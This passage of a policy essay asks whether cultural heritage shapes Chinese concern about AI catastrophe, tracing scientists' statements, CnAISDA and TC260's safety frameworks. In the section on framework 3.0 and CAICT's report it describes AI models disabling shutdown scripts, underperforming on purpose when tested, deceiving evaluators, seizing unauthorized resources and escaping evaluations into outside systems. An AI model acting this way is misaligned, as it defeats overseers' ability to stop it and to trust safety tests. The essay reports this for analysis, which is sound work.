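The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was largely about enforcement. Gardels reprints the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to argue that a design is safe before anyone uses it. Developers would test a model against "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability that suggest it may be close to a red line. Above a threshold, they would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the probability of harm is low, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The scientists also proposed research funds for verification, so that countries could check one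 another's claims. The Berggruen Institute, whose China Center had produced Song's account of Chinese calm, provided the building, and its president signed the statement.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants cited evidence that some existing models were able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records that they again met senior Chinese officials and company executives. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organization, adds that Geoffrey Hinton discussed the subject privately with officials.

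By April 2026, when the group met at the Royal Society in London, its most urgent concern was misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in both languages. The signatories expected criminals and other groups with very limited resources to gain, within a year, some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They thought biological attacks would follow more slowly and might cause mass casualties. Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, as one of the broader risks ahead.

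Among other measures, they wanted a legal compact requiring that models with dangerous capabilities be tested before release and delayed if necessary. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, because anyone can download these and they can't be recalled afterward. This is awkward for a Chinese scientist to endorse, because China's labs make most of the best open-weight models. In February 2025 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who signed three of the earlier statements, had publicly disagreed with Bengio about the dangers of open-source AI. She conceded that it might be easier to misuse, but argued that its transparency helped people find problems.

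The change of subject also makes the later signatures weaker evidence about culture. Song's argument concerns people's attitudes to a being more capable than themselves, which have little bearing on whether a terrorist could use AI to make a virus. Someone at ease with superhuman machines could have signed the London statement without inconsistency. The earlier warnings, about systems that escape control or deceive their makers, are much stronger evidence against her explanation.

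### Who signed

IDAIS has published lists of signatories for its first four meetings. The table counts people who work in mainland China and gives each person's first-listed affiliation. It therefore counts Tsinghua separately from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, although all the institute's signatories also hold Tsinghua posts.

| Meeting | Main subject | Signatories working in China | New to IDAIS | Chinese institutions |
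|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Existential risk, registration and shutdown | 4 of 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | 13 of 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety cases and verification | 11 of 31 | 4 | 7 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | 15 of 32 | 8 | 8 |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | At least 2 | Unknown | Unknown |

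The Venice figure would be 12 if it included Ya-Qin Zhang, who took part but is missing from one version of the list. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only Yao and Zhang from China.

The first four lists contain 25 different people from China. Six of them signed at least three times: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue, Fu and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Fourteen signed only once, including Huang Tiejun, who had written about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. Most of the less frequent signers attended a meeting in China. The number of Chinese signers rose from 4 to 15, so the organizers did find more scientists willing to sign. But concern may not have grown at the same rate, because more people from China could attend when the meeting was in Beijing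 or Shanghai.

The guests came from a wider range of institutions than the core. The founder of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of language models, signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun, another developer, signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent appears on any of the four lists. Leading Western labs were no better represented. The lists include two people who worked at Anthropic, Sam Bowman and Roger Grosse, and nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

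### The scientists build an institution

Several of the same people then helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the founders as policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who use their connections to promote an idea inside government. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

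At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Some of China's AI experts wanted a counterpart. Several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea at a BAAI conference in June 2024, and over the following months rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute. Websites appeared that purported to represent such an institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". China's counterpart officially launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit.

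The founders made it a network of existing institutions. Members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues suggest that this design meant the government did not have to choose between rival institutions.

CnAISDA's founding initiative drew directly on the scientists' meetings. In Venice, Yao, Xue, Zeng and the others had called for more scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", and for early-warning thresholds. Five months later the initiative repeated both requests, and called for the thresholds to apply to any AI that might threaten people with catastrophe or extinction. The Chinese version also refers explicitly to existential risk (生存性风险). France and India had announced their own institutes the month before, and neither mentioned that advanced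 AI might be hard to control. On this point, a body from a Confucian-heritage society expressed more concern about catastrophe than the French and Indian ones, the reverse of what the moderate claim predicts. This is only one comparison, though, and French and Indian labs were further from the frontier than China's.

CnAISDA has been able to do very little. When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models, although some of its members did. Its website was in English only. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to emphasize safety abroad and development at home.

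Singer and colleagues conclude that the concern of CnAISDA's founders appears genuine, but that the government probably supported them mainly because it wanted a voice in international discussions. Even if officials wanted only that, they would still have needed people to represent China, and a number of senior Chinese experts had already spent years on the subject. CnAISDA is therefore good evidence that those experts are concerned, but much weaker evidence that the state is. Singer and colleagues also describe CnAISDA's position as a minority one within Chinese AI policy, which remains focused on growth and competitiveness.

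### Chinese opinion, or the opinion of an international profession?

A skeptic could still doubt that this reveals much about China. Twenty-five people is a small number for a country with so many AI researchers. Most of them are senior, and at least seven have posts at Tsinghua University, which has had close ties to American education since its founding. The leading figures also have international careers. Yao taught at Princeton until 2004, Ya-Qin Zhang spent years at Microsoft, and Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

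The organizers were largely Western as well. FAR.AI ran the first meeting in partnership with Russell's center at Berkeley and a British foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, whose two founders work in the same Western safety community, hosted or co-hosted later ones. The organizers presumably invited people they expected to be sympathetic, not scientists who thought the whole subject absurd, and everyone who attended had to agree on one text. Those who attended might also have had reasons to stay on good terms with famous foreign colleagues. Tobin, reporting on the Venice meeting for *The New York Times*, calls the dialogues "a rare venue for engagement" between scientists from the two sides, so an invitation is worth having. On this view, the signatures show what one part of an international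 profession believes, and its Chinese members may hold that belief despite their heritage.

This objection is largely right about the moderate claim, because lists of invited people cannot measure how common concern is. A fair test would be to ask the same questions of random samples of Chinese and Western AI researchers with similar careers.

It does not rescue the strong claim, which allows no such group to exist. The people in question grew up with the heritage, they hold some of the most prestigious positions in Chinese science, and several have repeated the warning for years. How they came to believe it makes no difference, as Gerring's point about background causes implies. The objection also concedes more than its defenders might like. If a doctorate abroad and a few conferences are enough to overcome the effect of Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist tradition, that effect cannot be very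 strong, at least among scientists. (The people who go abroad may of course have been unusual before they left.)

Yao has also given his warnings in China, which makes the objection less convincing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." A year later he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Huang and Zeng were writing about superhuman AI before the first IDAIS meeting, so their interest cannot have come from the meetings, though it may have come from Western books and papers.

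Some Chinese warnings come from outside this circle. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, is not on any of the four lists. According to Concordia AI, he warned at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI that recursively improves itself.

The scientists have access to government, though some of the evidence for their influence comes from the scientists themselves. Xue chaired an advisory body for the science ministry that in 2021 published ethical norms, including a call to keep AI under human control. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as references when making policy. Zhang co-founded the dialogues and has an interest in their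 success, so his remark needs support from the official texts. Singer and colleagues write more cautiously that the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

These people differ in how explicitly they speak of catastrophe. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng joined a discussion of existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders organized on Capitol Hill, which Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) presents as a joint warning. In the remarks that MIRI quotes, Zeng said there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue said that international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, which someone could believe without fearing extinction. Yao and Zeng are stronger evidence of worry among Chinese experts than people whose views are known only from a shared text.

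The scientists' own remarks also contain very little that is recognizably Confucian or Daoist, which is a problem for the claim about form. One possible exception is in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Yao credits Shanghai with the right timing, location and people for AI safety governance, which sounds like a well-known phrase from the Confucian philosopher Mencius. But he was praising the city as a place to hold such discussions, and his argument about the danger would be just as familiar to people in Berkeley.

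Research papers are a broader measure of interest than signatures because nobody needs an invitation to write one. Singer and colleagues report a "noticeable uptick" by 2023 in Chinese technical work on AI safety, some of it explicitly about catastrophic risks. They give no annual counts, and a rising count would be weak evidence of growing interest unless safety papers grew faster than Chinese AI papers in general. The content is more informative. Chinese researchers wrote long surveys of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They also built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which a team would not need to test for if it cared only about keeping banned political content out of chatbots.

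## 2023 to 2026: official documents take up loss of control

In October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, President Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, summarizes the initiative as stressing risk prevention and steady improvement in AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. The initiative's text also calls for developers to keep AI under human control at all times, but does not explain how people might lose that control. Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In their 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues argue that by attending such events, prominent Chinese figures made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one ranked below economic growth.

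In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to establish a system for overseeing AI safety at its Third Plenum, a meeting whose decisions guide policy for years. The resolution mentions the system in a paragraph on public safety that also covers workplace accidents, food, drugs and biosecurity. The following month Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC, gave an interview on the plenum's decision. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuses he wanted to prevent were fabricated information, intellectual property violations and leaks of personal information, which are not catastrophic risks.

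### From an afterthought to a list of incidents

TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, was more specific. It has published a framework on AI safety every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists 26 risks, with loss of control last. It classes loss of control as an "ethical" risk, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It describes the risk in one sentence, in which a future AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans".

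The drafters did little about this danger. Their measures against ethical risks start with filtering training data and checking outputs, which would hardly stop an AI trying to seize power. Concordia AI noted at the time that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for frontier risks. Version 1.0 therefore fits the strong claim, which allows for regulators mentioning loss of control as a formality.

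Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, is harder to dismiss. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily report, quotes its new warning that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The drafters moved this scenario to a new category of "derivative" risks, meaning effects on society as a whole, such as falling demand for labor. They also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) translates the main countermeasure as "circuit breakers and one-click control", for use in extreme situations. This would not help much against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, but the drafters did choose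 it with loss of control in mind.

Chinese scholars interpreted the new principle as being about human survival. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes an expert commentary published on the CAC's website that refers to AI "breaking loose". The regulator did not write these commentaries, but it was willing to publish at least one.

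By September 2026 the drafters no longer treated the whole problem as hypothetical. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), misbehavior by models appears in the first group of risks, those inherent in the models themselves, three places below hallucination. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse commands. A box gives examples from industry reports:

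- a model that rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut it down
- a model that performed worse on purpose once it noticed that it was in a test
- a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to raise its score

The last example probably refers to the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The drafters conclude that such behavior makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. They still list a complete escape from human control as a possible derivative risk.

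Two smaller changes of wording point in the same direction. In version 1.0 TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In version 3.0 it added risks to the survival and development of humanity, and undertook to study common norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI. These commitments are substantive, and they count against the strong claim as far as officials and their advisers are concerned.

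The drafters attribute each revision to changes in the technology. In 2025 they cited reasoning models and the spread of capable open models, and in 2026 they cited agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The 2026 version has a nine-page appendix on agents, longer than its other two appendices combined. The CAC and other agencies had already issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. China's heritage did not change between 2024 and 2026, so it cannot explain why officials wrote so much more about the danger over that period.

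Cultural heritage might still have delayed Chinese officials, as the moderate claim predicts. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that imposed reporting duties on developers of very powerful models and referred to models that might evade human control through deception. TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework nearly a year later, and compliance was voluntary. But American labs were also ahead at the time, which would explain the delay just as well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Chinese officials expanded their text on loss of control over the next two years.

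### Weapons, open models and self-improvement

The frameworks also cover three related dangers. The table shows where each of them appears and what the drafters wrote.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Under "real-world risks": AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and could design cyberweapons | Among real-world threats: terrorists could get weapons knowledge from models, especially ones that can look up documents | Under risks to cybersecurity: attackers could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons, and agents could start attacks without any instruction to do so |
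| Open-weight models | No separate entry; under "cyberspace risks", flaws in a foundation model may pass to products built on it | Defects may spread from open models to others, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Under risks inherent in models: users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Self-improvement | No entry, though the drafters mention self-replication | Under "derivative risks": a sudden leap in intelligence | In the preface: AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively |

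The entries on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons describe a way to cause mass death and are clearly not about political speech, so they count against the strong claim. But like the scientists' later warnings about misuse, they have little bearing on Song's explanation.

The proposed countermeasures against using AI to make weapons are limited. In 2024 TC260 asked developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training and to get better at tracing how people use AI systems, to prevent uses such as making those weapons. It repeated the first request in 2025, although by then it recognized that models often train on broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind such weapons. In November 2025 a higher authority, the State Council's information office, published a white paper on arms control that calls the risks from combining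 AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI suggests in AI Safety in China that the white paper may have singled out chemicals because China had just co-hosted a workshop on them with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, which the state had generally supported. They find its proposed remedy unsatisfying, since it only calls for a stronger assessment of how flaws spread. In version 3.0 the drafters first criticize closed models, because a single company sets the rules and outsiders can hardly audit the models. They then add that nobody can recall an open model, as the IDAIS scientists had said in London in April. Officials who wanted only to promote China's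 own open models would probably have left that out.

The most striking of the three passages, on self-improvement, is in the preface to version 3.0. The drafters write that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, as models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. They call for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of this development will outrun human foresight and control. Nothing in the wording is distinctively Chinese, and Western writers on AI catastrophe have had the same worry for decades.

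That is a problem for the claim about form, that Chinese officials would express the danger in terms of their own tradition. Version 1.0 gives the claim some support, since the drafters put loss of control next to a risk that AI will upset traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The emphasis on self-awareness may also be a Chinese trait. The drafters included self-awareness in their 2024 and 2025 scenarios, as Zhao Tingyang and the 2021 paper on AGI had done before them, and Western researchers usually give it less weight. But the idea is not particularly Confucian, and the drafters left it out when they described actual misbehavior in 2026.

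### "Innovation first", and the legal weight of the frameworks

In version 3.0, TC260 calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance. In the same sentence, it proposes norms for catastrophic risks and says that development and security deserve equal emphasis. TC260 had already written in 2024 that China should "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and it has since expanded the text on loss of control without lowering that priority. This fits the moderate claim that regulators give the danger less weight. But a desire for economic growth would explain it at least as well, and governments in countries without a Confucian heritage also want growth.

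The three frameworks are technical documents from a standards committee, not laws, and companies may ignore them. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising AI products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a toolbox and suggests that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules.

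Guidance can turn into rules quickly in China. Sheehan and Singer report that four months after releasing version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to "extremely serious", based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

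China's standards, guidelines and legislation have so far done little to address the AI risks closest to catastrophe. The first standards to take effect covered the labeling of AI-generated content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that even the later guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but the legislature's more recent plans are vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that such a law is urgently needed, citing scientists' warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development of particular high-risk systems, but concedes that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the law is needed.

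Publishing the frameworks required so little of the drafters that they might have written them to impress foreigners. There is some evidence for this, since the committee presented version 1.0 as a way of implementing Xi's international initiative and publishes official English translations. But Sheehan and Singer think the main audience for version 2.0 was domestic. The committee released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, and the previous version had already shaped Chinese standards. The contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to follow any resulting rules. This makes it more likely that the drafters meant what they wrote, although it doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

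### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, and covers everything from factory accidents to threats against the state. It appears in both TC260's name and the title of its frameworks, but the official English versions use "Cybersecurity" in the name and "Safety" in the title. Jeff Ding avoids the choice by writing "safety/security" in his newsletter, ChinAI. An English reader who sees only "safety" may assume that a Chinese official has the same worries as a researcher in San Francisco.

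失控, the term for loss of control, is equally ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing, and distinguishes between something that stops working as intended and people losing the ability to manage it. The frameworks use the term in at least three ways. Version 1.0 applies it to self-driving cars and medical systems that fail because of improper use or an attack, and version 2.0 applies it to the spread of knowledge about weapons. Only the third use is about machines that escape human control. The number of times the term appears in official documents is therefore a poor measure of concern.

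Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that Western researchers have been too quick to see a shared concern. His main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. Developers must satisfy the CAC before they can legally launch a model. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend programs for preserving Uyghur culture, and two replied only with praise for the government's efforts.

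He is largely right about the binding rules. Sheehan and Singer, whom he criticizes for seeing convergence, also write that control of politically sensitive content has been the rules' "core driver". So the number of Chinese regulations with "safety" in the title is not evidence of concern about catastrophe. If officials always used the word this way, the Chinese record would be consistent with the strong claim, at least as it applies to them.

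But some passages cannot be about content, because they describe AI copying itself, hiding its abilities from evaluators or disabling its shutdown script. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan does none of these things. In version 1.0, TC260 also puts "information and content safety", which includes threats to "ideological security", in a different part of the list from uncontrollable AI.

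The two concerns may even reinforce each other. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the party fears AI could escape human control, including the party's. Rulers who care so much about control have reason to dislike a machine that nobody can stop, whatever they think of traditional Chinese philosophy. Colville's evidence still matters for the moderate claim because it shows how unequal the official effort is. Before releasing a model, a company must test it with thousands of questions about politics and other content, while installing a circuit breaker is only recommended.

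### A medium-to-low priority

The best evidence that Chinese institutions give loss of control little weight comes from CAICT. On November 24, 2025, it published a report with a method for ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI summarizes the results in AI Safety in China. CAICT gave data leaks by chatbots in certain industries a medium priority. It gave self-awareness and loss of control in AGI a "medium-low" priority because it considered them extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

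This counts against the strong claim, because CAICT calls the danger extremely severe. It does support the moderate claim, because a state think tank ranked the danger below chatbots that leak information. But CAICT's reasons have nothing to do with harmony or the place of humans in nature. They resemble those of the skeptic in the earlier example, whose calm should fade as machines improve. Ten months later, version 3.0 described models that had resisted shutdown and broken into outside systems.

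The method also lowers the ranking. A low probability alone does not justify a low priority, because a disaster a thousand times worse than a data leak but a hundred times less likely has ten times the expected harm. CAICT then counts the technology's immaturity as another reason to wait, although that immaturity is presumably much of why it thought the danger unlikely.

CAICT's other work suggests that it concentrates on dangers it can already measure. Along with the report, it released tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. The report does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those risks. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend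 to emphasize frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT's safety tests had also narrowed. The benchmark it introduced in April 2024 covered topics including a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update a year later covered only hallucination, as Ding points out in ChinAI. China's cultural heritage did not change in that year, so it cannot explain this shift either.

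CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report", 2026) describes a worldwide move away from large-scale risks and toward the problems that hold back industry. It cites France, which turned the series of AI safety summits into an "action" summit, and Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Because France and Britain made the same shift, China's is weak evidence of a Confucian effect. The report also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and mentions "technical loss of control" as a problem that conventional defenses cannot handle. An American group ran the experiment, so part of what Chinese officials know about misbehaving models comes from abroad.

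In the same month as CAICT's ranking, a group of experts gave catastrophe far more prominence. Zeng Yi, who had signed most of the scientists' warnings, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the group under the World Internet Conference, an annual forum that the CAC organizes. In their report on global AI governance, Zeng, Wang and colleagues propose a system centered on the United Nations that would use shared tests to give countries early warning of dangerous capabilities. If countries identified a catastrophic risk, emergency procedures would allow them to suspend experiments and stop the use of a model. According to Concordia AI's summary, the experts warn of threats to "even human survival" and of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence.

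The report's experts and contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI company MiniMax, and two from CAICT, the institution that ranked loss of control medium-low. Because the report had a British co-leader, it is a poor test of the claim about form. But it does show that an event run by China's main AI regulator gave a platform to people who feared extinction, which the strong claim would not predict. It is less clear how far the regulator shared their fear. Concordia AI noticed that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety, and concluded that experts were still driving this discussion without the country's top leaders.

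## 2024 to 2026: Chinese labs near the frontier, and their safety practice

CAICT ranked loss of control low partly because it considered the technology immature. In 2023 Chinese companies could have said that about their own models. But by November 2025, when CAICT published its ranking, the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best American ones, and their developers could no longer leave others to deal with the dangers.

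### Measuring the gap

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies run on their own servers. They usually measure how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. This lag has been a fair proxy for the gap between the two countries since about the end of 2024, because Chinese labs make most of the best open models and American labs make the best closed ones. It works badly for 2023, when the leading open model was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. It may also exaggerate the gap today, because Alibaba keeps its most powerful model closed, according to the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke 2026).

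SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scales scores on four benchmarks so that the best in each period is 100, then averages them. Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. It puts the later gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

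The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds a smaller gap. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The lag in hacking was longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model for hacking in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before.

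In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and with attacks on simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.AI's earlier model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and almost seven months before it on the network attacks. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave the 32-step attack to Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Lawfare interprets these results as a lag of about six months.

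Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, made a more recent estimate of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

| Date | Models | Ability | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
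| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 against GPT-4o | General | 7 months | Release dates of two models with similar scores |
| January to September 2025 | Best open against best closed | Hacking | 6–10 months | UK AISI's internal tests |
| October 2025 | Best open against best closed | General | 3 months | Epoch AI's index |
| May 2026 | Best open against best closed | General | 4 months | Epoch AI's index |
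| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against best closed | Hacking | 4–7 months | UK AISI's tasks and simulated networks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 against best American | Hacking | About 6 months | Lawfare's reading of the British and American tests |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against best closed | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI's hacking index |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against best closed | General | About 3 months | Raschka's calculation from Artificial Analysis scores |

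These methods differ too much for the rows to show a trend. But Epoch AI used the same index for both of its general estimates, and the lag it found was no shorter in May 2026 than in October 2025. A lab that stays three months behind the frontier still handles more dangerous models every year, because the frontier keeps advancing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% two years later.

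Models a few months apart can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In another part of the joint test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into attacks. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. UK AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag might not hold, because in April 2026 two American models had made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded.

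### Promises from Seoul and Beijing

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries, including Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* appeared, some time after the Shanghai conference of July 2025. The article calls compliance elsewhere "patchy". Chinese companies did worse than the rest, as the moderate claim predicts, but this is weak evidence because so few of them had signed.

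More Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, which an industry alliance under CAICT released in December 2024. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers finds that the wording closely mirrors the Seoul text. Colville, of the China Media Project, considers the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". Both could be right, since a company can copy a foreign text without sharing the fears behind it.

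CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign this time. Its signature would have meant more than most, because R1 had made it China's best-known AI company six months earlier. It may have disagreed with the new text or just disliked public events. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents (mentioned briefly in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

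For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven reviewers graded nine Chinese and foreign companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Preventing existential catastrophe was the weakest category across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four companies did not answer the survey: Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Since xAI and Mistral did not answer either, a Confucian heritage is evidently not necessary for such silence. A company might also refuse the survey because it distrusts the institute, which campaigns for drastic action against catastrophic AI risk.

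### Testing for catastrophe

The first detailed Chinese procedure for managing frontier risks came from a research institute. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, which the state backs, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework together with Concordia AI. The two organizations also tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of danger:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
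- strategic deception
- AI research that runs without human control
- self-replication
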